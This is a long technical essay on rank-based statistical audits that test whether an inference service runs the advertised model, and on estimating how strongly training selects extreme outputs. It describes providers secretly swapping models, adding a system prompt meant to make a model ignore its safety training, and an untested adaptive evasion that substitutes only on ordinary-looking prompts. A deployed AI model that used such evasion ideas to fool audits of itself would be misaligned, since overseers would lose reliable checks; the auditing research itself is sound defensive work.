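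*Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) proves that audits of this design, which call the model once per prompt, cannot guarantee power against every possible substitute. Suppose the genuine model gives one of K answers to each prompt with equal probability, and a substitute always gives the same answer to a given prompt, with that answer picked at random beforehand. Averaged over the possible picks, one response per prompt has the same distribution under either model. So for at least one such substitute, the test rejects no more often than it falsely rejects the genuine model, even if the auditor knows the genuine distribution perfectly. The test may still be powerful against the substitutes that providers actually use.

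### Five scores, and the one they chose

A rank test needs a score, and an audit has no natural notion of a better answer. Zhu and colleagues point out that the ideal score for their purpose would give every possible text a different value. If the service's ranks were then uniform on every prompt, its distribution over texts would have to match the trusted copy's. Such a score is impractical, so they compared five that the trusted copy can compute:

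- the log-likelihood of the response;
- the average token rank, where the token that the model considers likeliest at that point has rank 1, the next likeliest has rank 2, and so on;
- the average logarithm of the token rank, or log-rank;
- the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how uncertain they are;
- the ratio of the log-likelihood to the log-rank.

For example, a five-token response whose tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3, 1 and 20 has a log-rank of (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0 + 3.00)/5 = 0.82. A response that uses the most likely token every time has a log-rank of 0, the lowest possible.

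To choose among the five scores, they ran 500 trials. Each trial drew 10 prompts and 50 responses per prompt from each of two models, at a temperature of 0.5 and with at most 30 tokens. They then measured how well each score separated the two sets of responses, using the probability that a random response from one model outscores a random response from the other. Log-rank was consistently furthest from 0.5. The trials used the same source of prompts as the later experiments and some of the same pairs of models. This overlap can't raise the false alarm rate, since identical models have uniform ranks under any score, but it probably makes the test look slightly better against its rivals than it is.

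### Power against altered and replaced models

In most of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends a fraction q of requests to the substitute and the rest to the genuine model. They estimated the power at each q from 500 trials at the 5% level, then took the area under the curve of power against q. The area is 1 for a perfect test and about 0.05 for a test that can't detect the substitute, since that test still rejects 5% of the time.

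They compared the rank test with two other methods. For MMD, they sampled 10 responses to each of 10 prompts so that it also used 100 calls, fewer than half the number in Gao and colleagues' own design. The table shows the areas for quantized models on ordinary conversation prompts.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
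| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |

The rank test did best on all three 4-bit models, though its lead on Llama was small. No test worked well on the 8-bit models. The pattern was similar on programming and mathematics prompts, though MMD was ahead on the 4-bit Gemma and 8-bit Llama models for programming.

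The last column is weak evidence about how well the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works as a test of uniform ranks, because Zhu and colleagues applied it to the raw log-rank scores, with all the prompts mixed together, and not to the ranks. Some prompts get more predictable answers than others, and that variation can hide a small difference between models. The two sets of scores also come from the same prompts, which makes them more alike than the test's threshold allows for. When they compared each genuine model with itself on different hardware, this version of the test rejected at most 0.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Converting scores to ranks within each prompt avoids both problems.

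Larger changes were easier to detect. When the provider secretly added a system prompt designed to make the model ignore its safety training, the rank test's area was between 0.86 and 0.90 in all six cases, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for MMD. The rank test also did best when one of five open models replaced another. In the fine-tuning experiments, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B were trained on 500 examples from either Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, or BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers. The rank test detected the change within the first pass through the data with both datasets.

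Gao and colleagues had found something similar with MMD. After they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code, their test detected a change in how the model continued passages from Wikipedia. Training on one kind of text can change a model's behaviour on other kinds enough for a test of equality to reject.

### The live services

Zhu and colleagues then audited four deployments run by three companies, again with three open models. They repeated each audit many times and counted a service as different if the test rejected in more than half of the audits. The rank test rejected Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of audits at Nebius and 99% at Novita. It rejected Gemma-2-9B at Nebius in 31%, below their threshold. As a check, they ran the genuine models on a different graphics card, and the test rejected 6% to 9% of the time, slightly more than the nominal 5%.

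The fourth deployment, Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's inference service, shows that a trivial mismatch can mislead an audit. MMD rejected it every time, while the rank test rejected it only 19% of the time. The service omitted the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one place and disrupted MMD's position-by-position comparison. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%.

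The audit did not include a test against a provider who knows how the method works and could, for instance, substitute another model only on prompts whose answers would have ordinary log-ranks. The method also needs a local copy of the genuine model, so it cannot be used to audit closed models.

### What later papers found when they reused it

Several 2026 papers ran the rank test as a baseline for their own methods. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 36 open models. The test rejected all 630 pairs of different models and wrongly rejected two of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself, about what a 5% false-alarm rate predicts. But when the genuine model had a system prompt, which many honest providers add, the rank test rejected it 53% of the time and MMD rejected it 67% of the time. The paper's own method, which compares which tools a model chooses and ignores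 the wording of its answers, rejected it 7% of the time.

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to detect providers that secretly lengthen answers to bill for more tokens. Averaged over attack rates, the rank test detected these attacks 71.7% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a method designed for them. Without a system prompt, the rank test's false-alarm rate was 5%. Adding the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." raised it to 37%, and adding a short safety instruction raised it to 35%. These rates are averages over four models. With the helpful-assistant sentence, the test rejected Ministral-3-14B 97% of the time but Qwen3-14B only 5%.

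The test correctly rejects in these cases, because a model with a system prompt produces a different distribution of text from the same model without one. The rejections are false alarms only if the auditor treats them as accusations, since the test's hypothesis is too narrow to include every honest provider.

Mei and colleagues tried to widen that hypothesis. They generated responses from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which varied settings such as temperature, repetition penalty and system prompt, and set each test's threshold high enough to pass all of them. With 200 requests, about 20 of which went to a substitute model, the rank test and MMD both had zero power in the two settings they tried. Their own method had power 0.33 and 0.89. It first finds the temperature that best explains the whole batch, which accounts for most of the legitimate variation, and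 then counts the responses that are still far more surprising than they should be.

The reason is similar to the one in the third row of the statistics table above. An honest change of settings shifts nearly every response a little, whereas partial substitution adds a few very odd ones. A Cramér–von Mises threshold loose enough to allow the broad shift is too loose to catch 20 odd responses in 200. Mei and colleagues compared their method with one built for a stricter question, so the zero doesn't fairly measure how the rank test performs under matched settings. Their method doesn't fully solve the problem either, since it still flagged one provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with longer ones.

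Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe the rank test in *Ventor-QTest* but don't run it. They note that an audit can reject the claim that a service behaves like the advertised model, but that the service's output text alone can't prove which component changed or whether anyone intended the change.

### What must change to test for selection

Log-rank measures how unusual a text is according to the trusted copy, which has no fixed relation to the text's quality. If reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more predictable, their log-ranks fall and the ranks cluster near 0, while the same answers may rank near 1 on a reward model. The Cramér–von Mises test rejects whether the ranks cluster near 0 or near 1. A rejection in Zhu and colleagues' design therefore shows that the two models differ, but not that training selected for a goal. Their result on ordinary Alpaca instructions is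 an example, since that fine-tuning had no score to maximize.

A researcher studying selection can keep the audit's sampling, randomized ranks and use of one output per prompt, but needs a different kind of score. The score has to measure the goal in question, with higher meaning better, as a reward model or a count of passed tests does. Texts that serve the goal equally well should have equal scores, so that a change of style alone leaves the ranks uniform. An auditor instead wants every text to have its own score, so that no difference goes undetected.

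The statistic should be sensitive to shifts toward the top ranks. The mean-rank test or the sum of −log r suits a policy that improves its answers across most prompts, and a count of top ranks suits one that finds extreme answers on a few prompts. An auditor can run both kinds of test if they commit to this in the written plan beforehand and split the 5% significance level between them. A Cramér–von Mises test is also worth running, because it can detect ranks that follow a pattern other than the expected one.

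The system-prompt results apply here too. Differences between the trained policy and the base model that don't come from selection can also shift the ranks, such as a difference in formatting or length that the score happens to reward. A control similar to Mei and colleagues' remedy is to train a second policy by the same procedure but without using the scores, for example on randomly chosen base outputs, and compare its ranks with those of the policy under study. Even if the two clearly differ, other explanations of an upward shift still need to be ruled out.

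An audit only has to detect whether the ranks have shifted, but a study of selection also has to measure the size of the shift. For example, with 100,000 prompts, a mean rank of 0.503 gives z = 3.3, so the test would reject an even spread with a p-value of about 0.0005. The equivalent N for that mean is only 1.01.

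## How many base samples and how many outputs are needed

A rank study has two sample sizes. The number of reference samples per prompt, m, determines how precisely a researcher can place one output among the base model's outputs. The number of policy outputs, n, determines how precisely the researcher can estimate the distribution of ranks across outputs. A large value of one does not make up for a small value of the other. With a million reference samples on a single prompt, the researcher still can't tell whether the policy's answer there was typical. A million prompts with one reference sample each are enough to estimate the policy's win rate, but they give little idea of how far into the tail any answer lies.

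### Reference samples per prompt

Each reference sample either scores below the policy's output or does not, so the rank is a proportion, and for an output with percentile u its standard error is

√(u(1 − u)/m)

In the sky example, with u near 0.95 and m = 99, the standard error is about 0.022, so the tail probability is about 0.05 ± 0.02. The error is largest at the median, where it would be 0.05, and shrinks as u approaches 1.

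This makes high percentiles look easy to measure. But bits of selection depend on the ratio between tail probabilities, so an error of 0.02 is ruinous if the tail probability p is 0.001. The error relative to p is √((1 − p)/(pm)), and holding it to a fraction δ takes

m = (1 − p)/(pδ²)

Estimating a tail probability p of 1% with a relative error δ of 10% takes 0.99/(0.01 × 0.01) = 9,900 samples. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the shorter form 1/(pδ²), which is close enough when p is small. A 10% error is only 0.14 bits, and allowing an error of half a bit reduces the requirement to about 820 samples. At either accuracy, each further bit of selection doubles the number of samples needed.

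The formula assumes that some reference samples beat the output. When p is tiny, the estimate is most likely zero, which *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) counts as a substantial error because the error is as large as p itself. If none of m samples beats the output, a researcher can still bound p. The chance of that result is (1 − p)^m, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/m, because −ln 0.05 is 3.0. So p is below about 3/m with 95% confidence, a bound called the rule of three.

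With m = 99, the bound is 3% but the p-value for the same output is 1/100. They differ because only the bound concerns that output's percentile.

Certifying 20 bits means showing that p is below 2^−20, or one in 1,048,576. By the rule of three, this takes about 3.1 million samples, none of them better than the output. If answers average 200 tokens, the base model must generate about 630 million tokens for one prompt. An output with exactly 20 bits would still pass only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, an output needs a tail probability about 13 times smaller, or 23.7 bits.

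Biologists who test thousands of genes by shuffling their data face the same limit, and running more shuffles often takes too much computation. *permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a curve to the tail of the shuffled results.

Another option is to sample rare events more often than they naturally occur and correct the estimate for it. According to *Safe Start* (2026), such methods can make the required sample size grow with the logarithm of 1/p instead of 1/p. For text, this requires a sampler that often writes high-scoring answers and whose probabilities the researcher can compare with the base model's. The trained policy could serve as this sampler, but it would tend to miss high-scoring base outputs that training made rare.

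### Policy outputs

Suppose for now that the percentiles are known exactly. At the one-sided 5% level, the mean-rank test's threshold is 1.645 standard errors above 1/2, with a standard deviation of σ₀ = 0.289 per unselected output. Under best-of-N, the standard deviation around the mean of N/(N+1) is

σ_N = √( N / ((N+1)²(N+2)) )

For 80% power, the true mean has to clear the threshold by 0.842 of its own standard errors. Solving for n gives

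n = [ (1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ_N) / (N/(N+1) − 1/2) ]²

- Best-of-2 has a mean of 0.667 and σ_N = 0.236, so n = (0.475 + 0.198)²/0.167² = 16.3, or 17 outputs.
- N = 1.1 has a mean of 0.524 and σ_N = 0.284, so n = (0.475 + 0.239)²/0.0238², or about 900 outputs.

For N close to 1, the mean exceeds 1/2 by about (N − 1)/4, so halving N − 1 roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed. Detecting N = 1.05 takes about 3,400 outputs.

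A rank among m reference samples is noisier than an exact percentile. Without selection, its variance is 1/12 × (1 + 2/m), which is 20% higher than the percentile's variance at m = 10 and three times as high at m = 1. The table gives the number of outputs needed for 80% power, using the same normal approximation.

| Equivalent N | Percentiles known | m = 100 | m = 10 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
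| 2 | 17 | 17 | 21 | 54 |
| 1.5 | 49 | 50 | 59 | 153 |
| 1.25 | 162 | 166 | 196 | 499 |
| 1.1 | 900 | 920 | 1,080 | 2,720 |

For this test, a hundred reference samples per prompt are hardly better than ten. A large m is worthwhile for measuring how extreme the outputs are, which is hard to tell from the mean rank.

### The two counts together

If the policy performs like best-of-N, its output's percentile u follows the Beta(N, 1) law, and the number of reference samples it beats is then binomial with success probability u. Averaging over u gives the beta-binomial law:

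P(beats exactly k of m) = N · C(m, k) · B(k + N, m − k + 1)

where C(m, k) counts the ways to choose k items from m, and B is the beta function, the integral that normalises beta distributions. For k = m this reduces to

P(beats all m) = N/(N + m)

When N is a whole number, Beirami and colleagues' argument for the win rate against one base output also works for m base outputs, because all N + m draws are equally likely to score highest and N of them belong to the policy.

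With 100 reference samples, a best-of-10 output beats all of them 9% of the time, a best-of-100 output 50%, a best-of-1,000 output 91% and a best-of-10,000 output 99%. The last two are hard to distinguish without many outputs.

When N and m are both large, the number of reference samples that beat the output is roughly geometric: each count is m/(N + m) times as likely as the count before it. The equivalent N is then estimated by m divided by the average number of better samples. If 50 outputs meet only five better samples in total, at 100 reference samples each, the average is 0.1 and the estimate is 1,000. Its relative standard error is

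√( (1 + N/m)/n )

or 47% here. With known percentiles and the same 50 outputs, it would be 14%. To bring the error down to 10% with m = 100 takes 1,100 outputs and 110,000 reference samples. Using m = 1,000 cuts the outputs to 200 but raises the reference samples to 200,000. At 10% accuracy the total is 100 × (N + m), so for N = 1,000 it can't fall below 100,000. Pooling spreads the cost of a rare event over many prompts without removing it.

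### When every output comes out on top

Suppose that m = 100 and n = 50, and every output beats all its reference samples. If N is the same on every prompt, the probability of this is (N/(N + 100))^50. It equals 5% when N/(N + 100) = 0.942, which gives N = 1,620, so N is at least about 1,600 with 95% confidence. The rule of three, applied to all 5,000 reference samples, gives nearly the same answer (5,000/3 = 1,667). These data give no upper limit on N, since an unlimited maximizer would also beat every reference sample.

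One prompt with 100 reference samples can certify about 5 bits, but best-of-1,620 averages 11.5 bits. Getting from 5 to 11.5 depends entirely on the assumption that N is the same on every prompt. Without that assumption, the data show only that a policy output beats all 100 fresh base samples at least 94.2% of the time, averaged over prompts like these.

Several different policies satisfy that. Half the prompts could have N = 760 if the other half had an unlimited N. Or the policy could always find the best possible output on 95% of prompts and not improve on the base model on the other 5%. All 50 outputs would then still rank first about 8% of the time.

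Some conclusions hold without assuming any model of selection. Suppose 50 policy outputs each beat all 100 base samples. An output outside the base model's top 1% would do this at most 37% of the time, so at most 9% of the policy's outputs can fall outside the top 1%, with 95% confidence. But as many as 61% could fall outside the top 0.1%. Under best-of-1,620 that share would be 20%, so a researcher who reports a single N is claiming much more about the tail than the samples show.

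The bound is also sensitive to a single loss. If one of the 50 outputs had lost to a reference sample, a bound based only on how many outputs beat all 100 samples would fall from 1,620 to about 990. A simple way to check the assumption that N is similar across prompts is to draw perhaps 10,000 reference samples on each of a few randomly chosen prompts. If N is near 1,600 on every prompt, most of the outputs on those prompts will lose to several samples. An output that still beats every sample suggests that N varies or is much larger.

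### Stopping early

Many outputs don't need all m base samples. If the first ten all score higher than an output, it is plainly not extreme, and more sampling is unnecessary. In 1991 the statisticians Julian Besag and Peter Clifford proposed drawing base samples until h of them score at least as high as the output, or until M have been drawn. If the h-th such sample comes at draw t, the p-value is h/t. Otherwise it is the usual p-value for M samples.

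With h = 10 and M = 999, an unselected output needs 56 draws on average. *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) reports that for any fixed sample size, some choice of h and M gives the same power with potentially far fewer samples. Setting h = 1 stops the test at the first loss, which takes an unselected output about 7.5 draws on average. The p-value can then only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) notes that these p-values are exact, meaning that for each possible value c, an unselected output gets a p-value of c or lower with probability c. Stopping at the first loss also gives a quick estimate of how strongly an output was selected, because a best-of-N output beats all of its first t draws with probability N/(N + t), so the median number of draws to the first loss is about N.

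The savings come almost entirely from unselected outputs. As *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) points out, the rule can't stop early when the evidence for an effect is strong, and in a study of selection those are the outputs of most interest. The paper's remedy is to assume the worst about the draws not yet made. After t draws with ℓ losses, it supposes that the next h − ℓ draws would all be losses, which gives

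p = h/(t + h − ℓ)

With h = 10, this reaches 0.05 after 190 + ℓ draws, whereas a fixed design of about 1,000 draws cannot guarantee a rejection before draw 950. But a rejection doesn't precisely estimate the tail probability. If an output has no losses in 190 draws, its tail probability is below about 1.6%, and tightening that bound takes more draws.

### Reusing samples and splitting a budget

A researcher who stores the base samples with their prompts can score them with a second reward model without generating new ones, and can rank several checkpoints of one training run against the same set. The checkpoints' ranks then share the noise from sampling the base model, and this noise largely cancels when comparing them. The policy must not have trained on the stored samples, though, because it might have learned to reproduce the best of them.

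Several outputs on one prompt can also share a reference set, provided the test allows for the correlation between their ranks. With k outputs and m shared samples, the mean rank on that prompt has variance (k + m + 1)/(12km) without selection, which is 0.0175 for k = m = 10. Treating the ten ranks as independent would give 0.01, and a nominal 5% test would then raise false alarms about 11% of the time. Sharing uses generations efficiently. Ten outputs with ten shared samples take 20 generations and carry as much information as 4.8 known percentiles, while giving each output its own ten samples takes 110 generations and carries as much as 8.3. Extra outputs on one prompt don't provide information about other prompts, so sharing suits studies with few prompts to choose from.

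When each prompt has its own reference set of m base samples, the best m depends on c, the cost of a policy output, including finding its prompt, relative to a base sample. The mean-rank test needs a number of outputs proportional to 1 + 2/m, and each output with its reference set costs as much as m + c base samples, so the total cost is smallest at m = √(2c). If a policy output and a base sample cost the same, one or two base samples per prompt are best, and detecting N = 1.1 takes about 5,400 generations, compared with 93,000 at m = 100. If a policy output costs 50 times as much, m should be 10.

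A somewhat larger m is better for detecting rare extreme outputs. Suppose a policy beats every base output on one prompt in 20 and is otherwise unselected, and the test counts outputs that beat all their reference samples. With m = 99, an unselected output does this 1% of the time, and about 70 prompts give 80% power. With m = 10, it does so 9% of the time, and the test needs about 280 prompts for the same power, but 3,100 generations in total instead of 7,100. Because larger reference sets reduce the number of outputs needed from the audited service, they make sense in the audits by Zhu and colleagues, where calls to the service were the costly part.

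### How many references sufficed in training

Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference answers per prompt across their experiments with percentile-based training, which raises or lowers the probability of each training answer according to its estimated percentile. To test how much the number of reference answers mattered, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Magpie-Air, a set of 98,000 synthetic prompts with answers, and measured its reward on held-out prompts.

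When the base model had written the training answers, the reward rose steadily with the number of reference answers, but when a stronger model had written them, one or three reference answers were enough. Matrenok and colleagues explain that the stronger model's answers lie in the sparse right tail of the base model's scores, where extra samples don't necessarily improve the estimate. The standard error formula is partly consistent with this. At the 99th percentile, the error is only 0.10 with one reference answer and 0.02 with 20, compared with 0.50 and 0.11 at the median.

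This can't be the whole explanation, since the training data also included worse answers. In the preference dataset with reported percentiles, the preferred answers averaged about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. Perhaps a coarse estimate was enough because the two groups were so far apart. The percentiles of the base model's own answers are spread evenly, and the method has to pick out the few answers whose probability should increase. At β = 0.1, those are the top 23%, and training on the base model's answers overtook training on the stronger model's with relatively few reference answers. At β = 0.003, they are roughly the top 2%, which three reference answers cannot identify, and training on the base model's answers became competitive only with many references.

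For their final models, Matrenok and colleagues used one reference answer per prompt on Magpie-Air, three on another chat dataset and 20 on programming problems. These numbers don't carry over to measuring how extreme a given output is. Training can work with a single reference, which makes every percentile 0 or 1, because the errors partly average out over many prompts. A measurement of one output has no such average. Matrenok and colleagues also note that percentiles become less informative once the model has improved far beyond the reference model, and suggest updating the reference during training. In a measurement, that would mean ranking the output against a different base model.

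The 10^40 samples that they calculate for training on raw scores concern a different quantity, the average of exp(score/β) over the base model's outputs. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the relative error of an estimate from m samples is about

√( (exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/m )

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, getting this down to 1 takes e^100 samples, or about 3 × 10^43, which is more accurate than the paper's rounded figure. The average depends mostly on outputs about ten standard deviations above the mean, a level the base model exceeds about once in 10^23 draws. By contrast, the standard error of a percentile estimated from m samples is at most 0.5/√m for any distribution of scores, or 0.16 with ten samples.

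## Extreme-value estimates for outputs better than every base sample

Suppose another round of training produces an answer to the sky prompt that scores 9.3, higher than all 1,000 base answers. Its rank is 1, and the rule of three puts its tail probability below about 1 in 333, which is more than 8.4 bits. An answer scoring 30 would get the same bound, because the bound depends only on rank. But if the best base answers score about 8.7 and scores quickly become less common as they approach that value, an answer at 9.3 is probably much rarer than 1 in 333. Extreme-value theory uses this thinning to estimate how rare the answer is, but it requires an assumption about scores above the sampled range.

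### Why the highest scores tend to follow one family of curves

Choose a high threshold, discard every score below it and subtract it from the rest. The amounts left over are the *excesses*. In the mid-1970s, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan, and separately James Pickands, proved that the distribution of excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. Under this curve, the chance that an excess is larger than y is

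(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is the scale, which stretches the curve, and ξ is the shape parameter. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ).

Intuitively, if the distribution of excesses approaches a fixed form, up to rescaling, as the threshold rises, then raising the threshold again must give the same form. Only generalized Pareto distributions have this property. Dividing the probability that an excess is greater than a + y by the probability that it is greater than a gives (1 + ξy/(σ + ξa))^(−1/ξ), which has the same shape, ξ, and a new scale, σ + ξa.

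If the shape ξ is negative, no score can exceed the threshold by more than −σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, so raising the score by a fixed amount always divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and far above the threshold, doubling the excess divides that chance by only 2^(1/ξ), which is 4 when ξ is 0.5. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, sort reward distributions in the same way. Normal scores belong to the zero-shape class, Pareto scores to the positive-shape class, and bounded scores, such as those from a beta distribution, to the negative-shape class.

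The theorem requires that the highest of many draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, has a limiting distribution. Most common continuous distributions meet this condition. Whole-number scores may not, because the gaps between possible values need not shrink relative to the spread of the excesses. The draws must also be independent and come from one distribution, so a researcher should fit each prompt separately. If prompts are mixed, most of the tail comes from the few that tend to get high scores.

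### Fitting the tail

1. Choose the threshold. A low one lets in scores from the body of the distribution, which need not follow the curve, and a high one leaves few excesses to fit. Call the number of excesses k.
2. Estimate the scale and shape. Maximum likelihood picks the values under which the observed excesses are most probable. A simpler method, described in *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging*, uses only their mean ȳ and variance s². With the sign convention used here, ξ = (1 − ȳ²/s²)/2 and σ = ȳ(1 + ȳ²/s²)/2.
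3. Check the fit. The Anderson–Darling test compares the excesses with the fitted curve and gives extra weight to the extremes. The researcher can also refit at higher thresholds, where the shape should stay about the same. *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions* (2026), a study of Airbnb bookings, notes that this check presupposes data that are not truncated or otherwise distorted.
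4. Multiply the share of base scores above the threshold by the fitted chance of an excess larger than the output's own. With m base samples, the tail probability is (k/m)(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).
5. Attach an interval, for example by resampling the base scores with replacement and refitting many times.

In the sky example, suppose 50 of the 1,000 base answers score above 7.3, and their excesses have mean 0.364 and variance 0.110. Then ȳ²/s² is 1.2, the shape is −0.1 and the scale is 0.4. The new answer's excess is 9.3 − 7.3 = 2.0, or five times the scale, so the fitted chance of a larger excess is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. Multiplying by the 5% of base answers that score above 7.3 gives the estimated chance that a base answer outscores the new one, about 1 in 20,500, or 14.3 bits.

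The maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape has a standard error of roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.13 here. The table keeps the scale at 0.4 and varies only the shape.

| Shape | Highest possible score | Tail probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 9.3 | 0 | infinite |
| −0.1 | 11.3 | 1 in 20,500 | 14.3 |
| 0 | none | 1 in 3,000 | 11.5 |
| +0.1 | none | 1 in 1,150 | 10.2 |

All four shapes are compatible with 50 excesses. Refitting the scale for each shape narrows the range of estimates somewhat, because the best scale falls as the shape rises. The estimate is 1 in 4,900 at shape zero, where the best scale is 0.364, and about 1 in 2,100 at +0.1. It reaches zero at a shape of about −0.23, one standard error below the fitted value. By a normal approximation, about one refit in six would put the endpoint below the answer's score.

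The interval is therefore lopsided. A likelihood calculation gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 1 in 1,100 for the tail probability, but no positive lower limit. So the researcher can claim at least about 10 bits at 95% confidence, compared with 8.4 bits from the rule of three. The other 4 bits of the point estimate depend on the shape of the tail, which 50 excesses are too few to estimate precisely.

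Adding base samples reduces the error slowly. A standard error of about one bit would require 900 excesses, or 18,000 base samples at this threshold. Direct counting would need about 47,000 base samples for the same precision. Raising the threshold increases the noise. At 7.7, only about 17 excesses would remain, and the standard error of the shape parameter would be 0.22.

### Normal scores and the false endpoint

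The theorem describes a limit, and a sample may be far from it. Yano and colleagues point out that the distribution of the highest of many normal draws approaches its limiting form slowly. If base scores are exactly normal and there are enough samples to make noise negligible, fitting the top 5% with the moment formulas gives a shape of −0.13 instead of zero, and an endpoint 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. Normal scores exceed that endpoint about once in 11 million draws.

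For an output that is truly at the 1-in-10,000 level, the fit gives 1 in 14,000, which is good enough for most purposes. At the one-in-a-million level, it gives 1 in 95 million, overstating selection by 6.6 bits. Fitting only the top 1% gives a shape of −0.09, which still implies a maximum score, so a negative shape is weak evidence that scores have a ceiling. Overstating how strongly a policy is selected is more worrying than understating it if the estimate will support a claim that training found extreme outputs.

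### Small p-values in permutation tests

Genetics has the most developed practice of this kind. To test whether a gene is more active in one group than another, a biologist computes a statistic, then shuffles the group labels many times and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. The shuffled statistics correspond to the base samples' scores, and the real statistic corresponds to the score of the policy's output. The real statistic is often higher than every shuffled one.

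Knijnenburg, Wessels and colleagues (2009), in *Fewer permutations, more accurate P-values*, proposed fitting the generalized Pareto curve to the 250 highest shuffled statistics. They chose a large number because small errors in the parameters greatly affect distant extrapolation. If the Anderson–Darling test rejects the fit at the 5% level, they drop ten statistics at a time until the fit passes. When at least ten shuffles match or beat the real statistic, they use the plain count instead.

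They tested this on seven known distributions with up to a million samples, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. They treated an estimate as converged when its median had stabilized and the middle half of the repeats was within 10% of the truth on a logarithmic scale. The allowed error grows farther into the tail, and at one in a million it is a factor of four, or two bits. The table shows how many samples were needed for normal scores and for the Cauchy distribution, which has a very heavy tail.

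| True tail probability | Counting, normal | Fitted, normal | Fitted, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 9,000 | 4,100 | 840 |
| 10^−4 | 36,000 | 23,000 | 1,100 |
| 10^−5 | 260,000 | 62,000 | 1,300 |
| 10^−6 | over 1 million | 560,000 | 1,500 |
| 10^−9 | over 1 million | over 1 million | 1,900 |

Extrapolation greatly reduces the number of samples needed for the Cauchy distribution, but for normal scores the reduction is only a factor of two to four in the cases where both methods converged. If reward scores resemble normal ones, extrapolating from a thousand samples will not reliably measure 20 bits.

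With light tails the method often returned exactly zero, because the fitted endpoint fell below the real statistic. Knijnenburg and colleagues suggested cubing every statistic before fitting. Cubing preserves order, so it makes the tail heavier without changing the true tail probability. On yeast gene data it moved the fitted shapes from between −0.27 and 0 to between 0 and 0.6, and 100,000 shuffles then gave reasonable estimates of p-values below 10^−7. The fifth power sometimes needed even fewer shuffles, but the gains reversed at higher powers. Biologists still use the method, for example in *NLCD*, a procedure for finding causal relations among genes, to refine p-values from 1,000 shuffles.

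### How permApprox avoids zeros

A p-value of zero is always wrong for shuffled data, as Phipson and Smyth argue in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. It is also wrong for text, unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, because a base model gives every finite text some positive probability. The chance that a base output scores at least as high as the policy's output is therefore above zero. A fitted endpoint below the policy output's score must be wrong, since it implies that this chance is zero.

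In permApprox, Peschel and colleagues use this knowledge in the fit by accepting only values of σ and ξ that put the endpoint beyond the observed statistic by a safety margin. If the margin is too small, the estimate is far too small or underflows to zero, while too large a margin makes it needlessly conservative. Their margin grows with the standardized statistic, levels off for the largest statistics and shrinks as the number of data points per group rises.

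A study of language models has no counterpart to the group size, so a researcher borrowing the method would have to choose the margin some other way. In the sky example, with the shape held at −0.2, moving the endpoint from 5% to 10% further above the threshold than the answer raises the tail probability from 1 in 82 million to 1 in 3.2 million.

permApprox refines a p-value only if the plain estimate is below twice the significance level. Its threshold search starts with the top quarter of the shuffled statistics, using at least 250 of them, and stops when three successive thresholds pass the Anderson–Darling test. If no threshold passes, permApprox keeps the plain value, (b + 1)/(m + 1). In a chemical genomics dataset, the test rejected most of the tail fits, and a gamma curve fitted to the whole distribution did better.

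Peschel and colleagues first tested the method on simulated comparisons of two normally distributed groups, where they could calculate the true p-value. With 1,000 shuffles and 50 data points per group, the 2009 method gave a p-value of exactly zero in nearly half of 1,000 repeats, and with large groups it almost always did. Cubing largely removed the zeros but made p-values much too large. So did including the real statistic among the shuffled ones. The estimates from permApprox were never zero and stayed closest to the true values, though they too were increasingly overestimated as the groups grew. Simulations with exponential data and a rank-based test gave similar results.

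### What the case studies show about size

The first case study compares 118 genera (groups of related species) of gut bacteria in 485 exclusively breastfed infants and 212 infants who were never exclusively breastfed. After correction for multiple tests, permApprox found 13 genera significant at the 1% level from 1,000 shuffles. Ten million shuffles gave 11, ten of which were among the 13. The large run took 4.7 hours and the small one under four seconds.

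These results are good for deciding which genera differ, but the individual p-values are less reliable. For *Streptococcus*, the fit gave 2.07 × 10^−4 and the ten million shuffles gave 2.02 × 10^−4. But for *Terrisporobacter*, the unconstrained fit gave zero, the constrained fit gave 2.5 × 10^−9 and the ten million shuffles gave 1.0 × 10^−5. The constraint avoided the impossible value of zero, but its estimate was still about 4,000 times too small, an error of 12 bits. For the *Clostridium innocuum* group, the fit's p-value was 1,300 times too large, which Peschel and colleagues attribute to the coarse distribution of the group's shuffled statistics.

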